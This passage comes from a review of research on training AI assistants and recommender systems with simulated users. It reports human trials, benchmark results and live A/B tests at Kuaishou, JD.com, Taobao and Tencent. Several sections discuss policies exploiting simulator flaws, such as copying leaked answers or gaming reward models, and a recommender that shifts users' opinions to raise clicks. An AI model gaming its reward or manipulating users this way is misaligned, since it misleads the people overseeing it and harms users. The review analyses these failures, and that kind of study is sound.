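| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.4 points either way. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

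Training with the basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5. With the fine-tuned simulator, its score rose by only 12 points, from 60.9 to 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the highest score in every row.

The result of a cross-simulator test depends on which simulator plays the test user. With a basic role-playing simulator, the four trained assistants score within 1.1 points of one another, and a developer would conclude that the choice of training simulator hardly matters. With fine-tuned simulators, the same assistants' scores span about 10 points. A team that tests its policy only on other role-playing simulators could therefore miss most of this difference.

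The second fine-tuned simulator is the harder test because no assistant had trained with it. However, it is not independent of the first, since the data for both came from the same website.

### What 283 people preferred

In the human trial, Suh and colleagues compared the untrained assistant, the one trained with basic role-play and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Participants picked a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five rounds. In each round they saw replies from two assistants side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

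| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Each comparison includes at least 90 participants and 450 choices, with ties counted as half a win. Training with the basic role-play simulator raised the training score by 20 points, but people showed no detectable preference for the resulting assistant. The interval extends to a win rate of almost 55%, so a small benefit remains possible, but not the much larger one suggested by the training score. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear but moderate improvement, since people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply in about two out of five choices.

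In their explanations, participants often called the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts and tidy structure of the assistant trained with basic role-play, but often found its responses stiff and full of bullet points.

The trial's intervals cover variation between participants but not between training runs. There seems to have been only one run per simulator, and a second might have produced a somewhat better or worse assistant. The side-by-side format also mixes the two assistants' replies in one conversation, so the trial can't fully test a policy that asks a question now to give better help three rounds later.

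The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the simulators differed in how conversations began. The fine-tuned simulator started with real people's messages, while the basic role-play simulator generated its own. Testing the assistants trained with the two role-play versions that used real openings would have separated these effects, but no participant tried those assistants.

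### Real openings, personas and larger models

An automated test fills part of this gap, using WildBench's 1,024 difficult conversations with real users, none used in training. The assistant writes the next reply, and three LLMs that had no part in the training reward check it against about eleven requirements specific to that conversation. The assistant whose reply meets more requirements wins that conversation. Suh and colleagues ran this test on all their assistants, including some trained with larger or smaller simulators.

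| Simulator in training | Underlying model | Requirements met | Wins against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | Qwen2.5, 14B | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real openings | Qwen2.5, 14B | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Personas | Qwen2.5, 14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Personas | Qwen3, 14B | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Personas | Qwen3, 32B | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
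| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| None (trained on real logs) | – | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Replacing invented openings with real ones raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, and fine-tuning the simulator added 4.9. If people's preferences follow the same pattern, real openings account for more than a third of the advantage in the human trial. Personas added only about a point, and a direct comparison with the assistant trained on real openings alone found a difference within the margin of error.

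Making the role-playing model larger or more capable helped little. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player won 53.3% (±2.7 points) of its comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a range that just excludes an even split. The fine-tuned simulators gained more from size, almost entirely between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that met more requirements than the one from the largest role-player, so a service with records of its own users can probably spend its money better than on a larger model to prompt.

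The four main simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the training with an assistant half the size, which makes it less likely that the ranking came from a lucky training run. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming. The assistant's skill largely decides the result when a task has a correct answer, but in open-ended work it also has to find out what the user wants.

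The last row of the table comes from training without a simulator. The assistant received the beginning of a real conversation, wrote one reply, and was rewarded with the judges' score for it. On WildBench, it did about as well as the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator of the size used in the main experiment, with a win rate of 49.3% against it. WildBench favours training without a simulator, because the test also asks for a single reply to a fixed conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points with all five test users. No human participants compared the two methods, so the evidence that simulation has a small advantage in whole sessions over learning directly from logs comes only from LLMs.

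### A trial with customer-service agents

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) keeps the role-playing simulator but searches for better instructions to give it. The method, Persona Policies, starts with a program that writes personas. An LLM repeatedly rewrites this program, and the search favours versions whose simulated users resemble real customers and cover a wide range of their behaviour. The resulting simulated users might withhold an order number until the agent asks twice, or answer only the last of several questions. In a blind test, annotators judged them to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real users (80.0%) and far more often than the ordinary simulator (46.5%).

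The team then trained two customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. One learned from successful conversations with the ordinary simulator, and the other from a mixture that also included conversations with the new personas. Both used the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. Because the agents learned by supervised imitation of good transcripts and did not optimise a score, they had less opportunity to exploit a simulator's errors than they would have had under reinforcement learning.

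Thirty-six people held 239 chats with the two agents, without knowing which one they were using.

| Measure | Ordinary simulator | With new personas |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 116 | 123 |
| Task completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought it was completed | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Rounds per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

Chopra and colleagues describe the first difference as a 23% improvement, which is the relative change; the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. They report no confidence interval, but a standard calculation gives one of about −5 to +19 points. The true interval is probably wider, because each person held several chats. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take roughly 720 chats with each agent. They also report that the odds of success were 2.06 times as high after accounting for differences between tasks, again without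 an interval. The evidence for a reduction in unwanted actions is slightly stronger, although its interval also just includes zero.

The design of the trial may also have favoured the new personas. At each turn, participants saw two LLM-written cards, one suggesting a cooperative reply and the other suggesting that they express doubt, withhold information or push back. Participants typed their own words and could ignore the cards, but the cards encouraged the kind of resistance that the personas had been designed to imitate. The experiment is a promising sign that training with more difficult simulated users works better, but it is much weaker evidence than the trial with 283 people. The experiment also had no untrained agent for comparison, so it can't show whether training with the ordinary simulator helped.

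### Studies in which simulators did the testing

Wang and colleagues, who derived the bound on accumulated simulator errors, also trained assistants for two tasks. In one, the assistant edits a document while the user gradually explains what it should say. This task is scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a target text. In the other, the assistant helps a student with mathematics. The results are averages of three runs on 200 test cases per task.

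| Training | Document score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In the test, a large language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user and judged the mathematics answers; no people took part. Wang and colleagues present the fine-tuned simulator as grounded in human behaviour, but it learned from conversations in which Qwen3-235B also played the user. They also call the test independent of the training simulator, which is hard to accept given that both relied on the same model. The experiment shows that training with an imitation of the eventual user can help, especially in document editing, though the 2.2-point advantage in mathematics is within the variation between runs. A trial with people would be needed to show whether training with an imitation of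 people helps in the same way.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Meta, trained their simulator on human conversations and on people's own reports of why they had sent each message and how they had reacted to the reply. They then trained it further, rewarding it for 13 awkward habits found in those reports, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. Finally, they used the same algorithm to train two agents, one with this simulator as the user and the other with GPT-5.5.

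The final tests again used simulators, nine that neither agent had encountered before. Five were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 5, and four were built to simulate people. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 against the other agent's 26.10. The average gain was about 3.4 points with both groups, whereas Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator gave its largest advantage with the more human-like test users. MIMESIS therefore looks like a better simulator to train with in general, but its results do not show a special benefit with human-like users. Using MIMESIS's private thoughts as extra feedback raised the agent's average to 31.09.

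Phan and colleagues also compared simulators with people directly, but only for an agent they had not trained. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. Zhou and colleagues recorded the same 63.6% for an older agent, GPT-5.2, so the comparison may mix two agents and exaggerate the gap.

The method in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the recommender systems in which one LLM supplies both the reactions and the reward. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5 that can be used to train the assistant. Naous and colleagues report that training on this rating worked about as well as using separate LLM judges and cut computation by more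 than half. The saving is plausible, since judges occupied four of the eight processors in Suh and colleagues' training runs. Naous and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned simulators trained better assistants than prompted ones did. Their summary of these results doesn't mention any trial in which people used the assistants.

The simulator learned from real messages, but Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed the thoughts and private ratings behind them from the conversation. On new conversations, the simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 to 0.45 with Gemini's, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 for prompted versions of the same models. An assistant trained on such ratings is therefore optimised against an imitation of Gemini's guesses about what users thought.

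### Exploited quirks or missing practice

Training with basic role-play may have failed to help people for either of two reasons. The assistant may have exploited quirks of its simulator, as the film policy does when it learns to recommend prize-winners because the simulator overrates them. The remedy would then be earlier stopping or a better reward. Or the assistant may have lacked practice with realistic users, as a film policy would if every simulated viewer began by listing their tastes. In that case, the simulated users would need to be more realistic.

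An assistant that has learned to exploit a simulator should score higher with it than an assistant trained with a different one. Suh and colleagues found no such advantage in their cross-simulator test. When basic role-play simulated the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator instead scored 88.7. This is the study's best evidence against exploitation, although both scores are so near the maximum that an exploit could have added little.

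Lack of practice also explains how the gap changed over a conversation. When the role-player was the user, the gap between the assistant trained on role-play with real openings and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator stayed about the same however long the conversation lasted. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the role-play assistant's score fell faster. Its training had included few of the vague or incomplete follow-ups it now faced, and each poor answer made the next round harder.

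Suh and colleagues favour both explanations, describing the role-play assistants as optimised for a narrow band of simulator-specific behaviour. Their data support the missing-practice explanation more strongly. However, they chose each assistant from the point in training where the reward began to level off, so their results would not show an exploit that develops later.

The LLM judges may be part of the problem too. They scored the assistant trained with basic role-play 12 points higher than the untrained one, even when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, yet people found it no better. Either the fine-tuned simulator is still too easy a user, or the judges give high scores for something people don't value, such as tidy bullet points. All the assistants were trained with the same judges, so a shared error of this kind wouldn't explain why one simulator led to a better assistant than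 another, but it could explain why people's preferences were so much weaker than the scores suggested.

Other experiments look more like exploitation. In Wang and colleagues' document task, training with a prompted simulator lowered the score from 32.2 to 26.1, below that of the untrained model. The reward was a fixed formula, so the simulator couldn't inflate it directly. But they found that prompted simulators tended to leak the correct answer, so an assistant could learn to wait for the target text and copy it. The assistant's output also grew by about 60%, so it may have learned a different bad habit. The earlier LOGIGEN experiment is clearer evidence of exploitation, because the agent's score fell only with the unfamiliar simulator.

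Policies therefore seem both to train on too little variety and to exploit flaws in their simulators, and a single test at the end of training can't reliably tell these problems apart. If a policy's score with an unfamiliar simulator rises more slowly than its training score, it probably needs more varied practice. If that score starts to fall, the policy is probably exploiting flaws in the training simulator. Confirming either pattern would require people to try several versions of the policy from the same training run, and none of these studies reports such a trial.

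### Resemblance to people and value for training

In the User-Sim Index comparison, several models fine-tuned to imitate people were the least human-like customers. One of them, UserLM, had learned from WildChat users in much the same way as the simulator that trained Suh and colleagues' best assistant. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because UserLM had to play an airline or shop customer, whereas Suh and colleagues' simulator played the kind of user it had learned from. They expect that their simulator would also struggle with the customer-service tasks. ConvApparel's fine-tuned simulator, unlike UserLM, had also learned from the kind of user it played.

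MIMESIS supports this explanation. It is also fine-tuned, but its training included customer-service conversations and practice in reasoning before it replies. Phan and colleagues report that it scored higher on the User-Sim Index than the leading commercial models, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't prevent a good score.

Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' messages with real ones in nine ways and checked which of these measures predicted the quality of the assistants trained with the simulators. Similarity in meaning, in the spread of message lengths and in when the conversation ended roughly matched the assistants' ranking, but average word length and the use of capital letters did not. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned one usually stopped when the real person had. The comparison covered only a few simulators, so it suggests which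 differences matter but doesn't establish a rule for choosing a simulator.

Naous and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. Their fine-tuned simulator with 27 billion parameters was far closer to people in the general statistics of its language than the prompted version of the same model, but it was worse at criticising the assistant when real users had done so (69.9 against 72.4, where 100 is perfect agreement). A simulator can therefore score well on average across many such measures and still do badly on the one that matters for a given policy. For a recommender, the simulator's ability to leave at the right moment probably matters more than its spelling, because it determines which sessions the policy learns from.

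### From assistants to recommenders

The finding most likely to carry over to recommenders is that a large gain with a role-playing simulator may not benefit people at all. The explanation doesn't depend on the assistant's task, and SUBER and similar systems use the same kind of prompted user. Conversational recommenders are the closest case, because they also have to work out what someone wants from vague messages. Because taste has no correct answer, recommending a film may also be more like creative writing, where realistic users helped most, than mathematics, where they made no clear difference.

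The size of the benefit is much less certain to carry over to film recommendation. In Suh and colleagues' study, the simulator produced only the user's messages, and separate judges could assess the finished text. Judges can't assess a film recommendation from the text alone, because its quality depends on whether the person likes the film. If the simulator also supplies the rating, its scoring errors enter the reward, and more realistic replies don't correct them. A policy could learn to ask excellent questions and still end every conversation by recommending a prize-winning film that the simulator rates too highly.

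Fine-tuning also helps less when the logs lack the important reactions. WildChat covers vague, impatient and confused users quite well because people had typed all kinds of requests into ChatGPT. But a film service's logs may have no record of viewers choosing a comedy as a break from prize-winners, and a simulator trained on them would copy the high ratings that a few enthusiasts gave the prize-winners.

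Even with good data, the policy may lead users into situations that the records don't cover. To limit this, Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated session partway through a real one and simulating only a few more steps. This keeps the simulator close to its data but makes long-term effects harder to learn. For the film service, a session of three simulated films after two real thrillers would be just long enough to reveal the comedy break. They also suggest occasionally releasing the policy to some users and retraining the simulator on their reactions, which would eventually supply the missing ratings of prize-winners.

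A recommender team could also copy the design of the human trial by keeping the reward, algorithm and starting policy fixed and varying only the simulator. In the writing trial, Suh and colleagues could measure a win rate to within about four points with about 450 choices per comparison, and participants took a median of about two minutes to compare two replies. A trial of film recommendations would take participants longer because they would need to watch the films.

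## Evidence from deployed recommenders

A company with millions of users can A/B test a new policy on a small share of them, without recruiting people for a trial. Several Chinese companies have published such tests of recommenders trained on a stand-in for users' reactions. The stand-in is rarely an LLM playing a user, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about role-playing simulators.

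### Virtual-Taobao

In *Virtual-Taobao*, an early example, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to rank search results on the shopping site Taobao, a task close to recommendation. They first ran a random ranking policy on some real traffic and used the roughly 400 million records they collected to build two neural networks. One generated customers with search requests, and the other imitated customers' decisions to buy something, turn the page or leave after seeing a page of results. The policy received a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

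The simulated customers behaved most realistically when the new policy resembled the old one, but such a policy could improve very little. Without any restraint, the learning algorithm (TRPO) easily produced policies that did well with simulated customers and badly with real ones. Shi and colleagues would have liked to penalise distance from the old policy, but they note that in practice the old policy is unavailable. They used a rougher measure. An action in their system is a list of numbers, *a*, that sets how the engine sorts products. Most recorded actions had a small norm ‖a‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Their Action Norm Constraint reduces the reward for larger actions:

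r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here μ is the norm at which the penalty starts and ρ is its strength. With the paper's settings of μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, a purchase after an action of norm 0.51 earns 0.67 instead of 1. The constraint has the same purpose as the penalties for unfamiliar recommendations described earlier, but it depends only on the size of an action, and a small action can still be unlike anything in the records.

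In live tests, the constrained policy always beat the unconstrained one in the number and value of goods sold. Shi and colleagues then compared the constrained policy with two supervised methods trained on the same records. Customers bought something on 10.1% of result pages with the constrained policy, and on 9.6% and 9.8% with the supervised methods. Revenue was also more than 2% higher with the constrained policy.

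This shows that a policy trained entirely in a simulator can work with real customers. Taobao's regular ranking wasn't part of the comparison, so the results don't show whether the policy was better than it. The team could run only two policies at a time, so the three purchase rates don't all come from one test, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

### Reward models, judges and personas

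More recent systems use three kinds of model to score recommendations. A learned reward model predicts a viewer's reaction from patterns in the logs, so its errors come mainly from gaps in those logs. An LLM judge uses descriptions of the viewer and the film to grade how well they match, so its errors come mainly from its training text. An LLM persona simulates the viewer. It can make the same mistakes as the judge, but it may also select what to watch and when to leave, so its errors can change the rest of the session.

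Some systems mix these roles. In *SR-Agent* (2026), for example, an LLM takes the user's perspective and looks for defects in lists of recommendations, so it is partly a persona and partly a judge. The distinction still matters because a successful live test of a reward model provides little evidence about whether a persona's ratings are safe to optimise.

### Kuaishou's comparison of rewards

The most detailed live comparison of rewards comes from Kuaishou, whose two main short-video feeds reach 400 million people a day. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three ways of training the same recommender.

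In the first method, the policy proposes videos and a learned reward model scores them, combining several objectives into one number. The second uses only videos that people were actually shown, and compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch on this measure get an advantage of +1, videos the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest have no effect. The third method uses both kinds of reward.

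The table shows some of the changes relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1. Kuaishou Lite is a separate version of the app.

| App | Measure | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou | Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou | Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Kuaishou | Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
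| Kuaishou Lite | Time in the app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Kuaishou Lite | Watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Kuaishou Lite | Likes | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
| Kuaishou Lite | Comments | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

The team objects to reward models for two reasons. Generating and scoring new proposals takes so much computation that OneRec-V1 could do it for only 1% of users. Reward models also have biases that can lead to reward hacking, whereas the team argues that real feedback directly reflects what users prefer.

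The live results show no clear sign of reward hacking. The version trained on the reward model beat the baseline on all eight measures in both apps, and it raised likes and comments much more than training on real feedback did. The team attributes this to the reward model combining many objectives, whereas the real-feedback reward depends mainly on watch time. Even so, watch time in Kuaishou Lite rose more with the reward model than with real feedback.

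These gains also don't measure the benefit of the reward model. OneRec-V1 already used one, and the main change in the first version was a new network architecture. The test didn't include the new architecture without reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much any of the three rewards contributed.

The difference in app time between the reward model and real feedback is too small to show which is better. The team had also tested what it describes as the same real-feedback setting in another experiment, where app time rose by 0.227% in Kuaishou and 0.353% in Kuaishou Lite, compared with 0.299% and 0.213% in the table. The real-feedback results therefore differed between experiments by 0.07 and 0.14 percentage points, more than the gaps of 0.03 and 0.05 between the two methods. The larger differences in likes are more convincing.

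That other experiment also compared sources of feedback. When the policy learned only from reactions to videos chosen by Kuaishou's older recommendation pipeline, watch time in the main app rose by 1.05%, but views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When it also learned from reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%, but watch time rose by only 0.65%. A recommender must be deployed to collect such reactions to its own choices, because old logs don't contain them.

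### When a reward model helps

*OxygenREC-v2*, a paper from the shopping company JD.com (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), identifies two problems with using a separate ranking model as the reward. The ranking model is unreliable for recommendations unlike those in its training data, so the recommender can exploit the ranking model's errors. Engineers also have to combine rewards for ranking, diversity and other goals, which can conflict. Tang and colleagues trace both problems to an earlier stage of training, in which the recommender learns which products people engaged with but not whether they clicked on a product, added it to the basket or bought it.

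Their alternative puts this information into the recommender itself. During training, the model receives an instruction that specifies whether the user clicked on the target product, added it to the basket or ordered it. In deployment, engineers set the instruction to match the page's goal, such as an order on a checkout page. Further training then rewards the model for matching products the user actually engaged with. The model represents each product as three codes, from broad to specific, and earns partial credit for matching the broad ones. A copy of the model that also receives the user's later actions as input provides extra guidance during training.

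In offline tests, the new method raised the share of cases in which the first recommendation was right from 4.62% to 5.64%. A version trained with an external ranking model reached 5.54%, so most of the gain was possible with the kind of reward that Tang and colleagues criticise. Their own model reached 5.52% with supervised learning alone, without any reward or guidance from later actions. The advantage of removing the reward model was clearer in a longer list. The right product was among the top 512 in 44.14% of cases with the new method, compared with 43.24% for the original and 43.09% with the external ranker.

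The live evidence is also mixed. Tang and colleagues ran tests of five to eight days on six parts of JD.com. Five of the tests covered only the new instruction and its associated training, and purchase conversion rose significantly in all five, by 1.6% to 4.4%. The reward-free final stage had one live test, on product pages. Sales value rose by a barely significant 4.3% (p = 0.048), while conversion rose by a non-significant 0.56%. No test directly compared the new method with using a ranking model as the reward.

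In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 candidate products for each user, first by the policy's own probabilities and then by a ranking model's scores. The product the user chose was in position 15.8 on average in the policy's order and 15.3 in the ranking model's. The ranking model therefore barely helped overall, though such a model can still be useful in some cases.

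The average combines large effects in opposite directions. In the 42% of cases where the policy placed the right product outside the top third, the ranking model moved it up from position 30.1 to 18.7 on average. A random order would have moved it to about 25, so the model's ranking was informative. Xu and colleagues' averages imply that in the other 58% of cases the model moved the right product down by about 7.5 places.

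The method therefore uses the ranking model's score only when the policy has trouble finding the right product and the ranking model clearly separates that product from irrelevant ones. Otherwise, the policy learns directly from the recorded choice. In a live test, the method increased product page views by 0.43%. Offline accuracy peaked at 12.18% during training and fell to 11.63% by the end, so the choice of when to stop training still mattered even though the score was used selectively.

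*GenRec* (2026) comes closer to isolating the live effect of reinforcement learning. JD.com gave two versions of a recommender 10% of homepage traffic each for a month. One had only supervised training, and the other had further reinforcement learning. According to Tang and colleagues, the reward came from a learned preference model with a check for relevance. Compared with the existing system, the supervised version raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%, while the version with reinforcement learning raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 1%, and most of the improvement came from supervised training. The paper reports that both versions beat the old system significantly, but not whether they differed significantly from each other.

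### Combining an LLM judge with a business reward

*S-GRec* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent, uses an LLM judge to help train a recommender of advertisements. The judge is a 4-billion-parameter model that grades each advertisement on its fit with the user's long-term interests, its fit with their developing interests, its novelty, and its suitability for the time and place. A second step weights these grades differently for different users and adds them up. The team trained the judge on about 20,000 sets of grades and 40,000 comparisons between advertisements, all checked by people.

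The judge is not the only source of reward. There is also a business reward, eCPM, which is the expected revenue from showing an advertisement a thousand times. For every candidate, the program calculates separate advantages from the business reward, A_b, and from the judge, A_j, then combines them:

A = A_b + λA_j

If the two advantages have opposite signs, λ is 0 and the judge has no effect. If they have the same sign, λ is the smaller absolute value divided by the larger, so the judge's contribution never exceeds the business advantage in magnitude.

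The film service could use the same rule with a reward based on viewing records instead of revenue. Suppose that reward gives a thriller an advantage of +1.2 and the judge gives it +0.6. Then λ is 0.5, the judge adds 0.3, and the total is +1.5. For a comedy with advantages of +0.4 and +1.6, λ is 0.25 and the total is +0.8. For a prize-winner with −0.8 from the records and +1.2 from the judge, the judge's score has no effect and the total stays at −0.8. But if the reward based on records also overrates prize-winners, adding the judge's score can double the error.

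In Tencent's advertising system, the two signals pointed in the same direction only 49.8% of the time, about as often as two unrelated signals would. On public Amazon data, with recorded purchases in place of revenue, simply adding the two rewards lowered the share of cases with the right office product in the top ten from 16.3% to 9.0%. The full method raised it to 16.9%. The rule for disagreements mattered less than this contrast suggests. Removing it but keeping the limit on the judge's influence left accuracy unchanged for office products and lowered it from 16.3% to 15.9% for industrial products.

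Using the judge on only 5% of training cases preserved over 99% of the method's offline performance and made the method practical to deploy. Jiang and colleagues then tested S-GRec on 5% of advertising traffic in WeChat Channels, a video service. Compared with the existing system, total sales value (GMV) rose by 1.19%, clicks rose by 1.16% and the dislike rate fell by 2.02%. The fall in dislikes is encouraging because irritating or misleading advertisements can also raise clicks.

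The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed. Testing a version with only the business reward would have shown this. Replacing the judge's grades with random ones would be another useful control, because the combination rule limits the harm that even a useless judge can do.

### Settings chosen with simulated users

The closest live evidence on LLM personas comes from SimUSER. Bougie and Watanabe used its simulated users to choose settings for a food recommender, not to train a policy. They compared these settings with the original ones and with settings chosen for their NDCG on past data.

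| Measure | Original settings | Chosen by NDCG | Chosen by SimUSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items viewed | 52.1% | 53.5% | 56.1% |
| Page on which users left | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Satisfaction | 3.82 | 3.86 | 4.09 |

Users went about 21% further through the pages with settings chosen using SimUSER than with the original settings. Settings chosen using NDCG made little difference, which supports the argument that accuracy on past data predicts live engagement poorly.

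Bougie and Watanabe give very few details of this experiment. They present the figures as online performance but also say they used their archive of 55 past A/B tests, so it is unclear whether they ran a new test or chose among versions the company had already tried. They also don't explain how they measured real users' satisfaction. In their simulations, the LLM playing the user gives a satisfaction score when it leaves.

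Even a well-documented success of this kind would provide little evidence about training, because choosing among a limited number of settings gives a recommender few chances to exploit the simulator. SUBER's policies were trained by reinforcement learning on an LLM persona's ratings, but none of the live tests described here involves a policy trained that way.

### What company tests can miss

Companies decide which of their tests to publish, and a policy that scored well on its reward model but failed with users is bad publicity. Suppose a company tests 20 new policies, none of which has any real effect. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. If the company publishes only that result, readers can't tell it from a real improvement. Selective publication also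 exaggerates real effects, because results inflated by chance are more likely to look impressive. The MiniOneRec paper reports a case in which the reward rose while accuracy on past purchases fell, but comparable accounts from live systems are hard to find.

Most of the tests are also short. OneRec-V2's main test lasted one week, and JD.com's tests of OxygenREC-v2 lasted five to eight days. Users may try an unfamiliar kind of recommendation for a few days and then lose interest, or put up with a worse service for weeks before they leave. In the OneRec-V2 test, time in the app rose by 0.467% in Kuaishou and 0.741% in Kuaishou Lite, but seven-day retention rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%. Retention may be harder to change, but this difference is a reason not to treat extra time in the app as proof that people will keep coming back.

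A test that measures only viewers' responses can also miss effects on video creators. Kuaishou ran a separate test in which OneRec-V2 handled every request from 1% of users. Likes, comments and shares rose sharply, but views of *cold-start* videos, which are new and have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% in Kuaishou and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. Most creators would hardly notice a change affecting only 1% of users. If OneRec-V2 handled every request from all users, new creators could lose much of their audience, and viewers might eventually have fewer good videos to choose from. The OneRec team calls the fall a critical challenge.

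The most serious limitation is that engagement is only a proxy for whether people were glad of what they saw. An A/B test avoids the simulator's errors by using real viewers, but it still measures clicks, sales or minutes watched. Even feedback from real users can therefore reward the wrong thing. Raw watch time, for example, would favour long videos, so Kuaishou compares videos of similar length.

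The film service could make this mistake even with a flawless experiment. Its viewer leaves after three films if the service shows only thrillers, but watches all five if it shows festival prize-winners, rating each a 3. In an A/B test that counts films watched, switching from thrillers to prize-winners would raise engagement by 67%, from three films to five, even though the viewer's total rating would fall from 18 to 15. The same test would show no difference between the prize-winners and the comedy break, which also keeps the viewer for five films but earns a total rating of 31.

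Other measures, such as Tencent's dislike rate, can reveal part of this problem, although many unhappy users never press the button. *OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplemented an A/B test of Kuaishou's shopping search with manual ratings of the results. Orders rose by 2.11%, the share of result pages rated good by 1.37%, and the relevance of products to the search by 1.65%. Raters can judge whether a product fits a search, but to learn whether viewers enjoyed a film, a service would have to ask a random sample of them in both test groups, including some who had stopped using the app.

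## When the policy changes the user it is scored by

When viewers say whether they enjoyed a film, they judge it by their own tastes, which recommendations can change. A policy can therefore raise its ratings by making people easier to please, without finding better films for them. These higher ratings may be accurate because the users have changed, whereas the simulator's rating of the festival prize-winners was wrong.

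### The path through the user's opinions

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe this failure with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. On the path that designers intend, a recommendation leads to a click and the click earns a reward. A second path runs through opinions that the recommender can't observe:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

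They illustrate the hidden opinions with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the photos. The students' records are identical, but they will probably react differently to an article on federal politics.

User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' opinions. A policy *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Tampering can be learnable without being exploited, because training may never find the opportunity.

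Taken literally, the definition also covers the comedy break, because a policy recommends the comedy only for its effect on what the viewer wants next. The definition therefore identifies influence but does not distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most proposed remedies for systems that tamper with the rule for calculating their own reward don't work for recommenders, because the rule stays the same (one point per click, for example) while the person clicking changes. One remedy that might carry over is to reward the policy according to a model of the user's original tastes. But someone who developed an interest in politics independently of the recommender would then keep getting recommendations based on an outdated model.

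### A news recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated readers, each of whom received 30 articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each click earned the recommender one point. A "strong left" reader started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing reader received an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rose on average, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies findings that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

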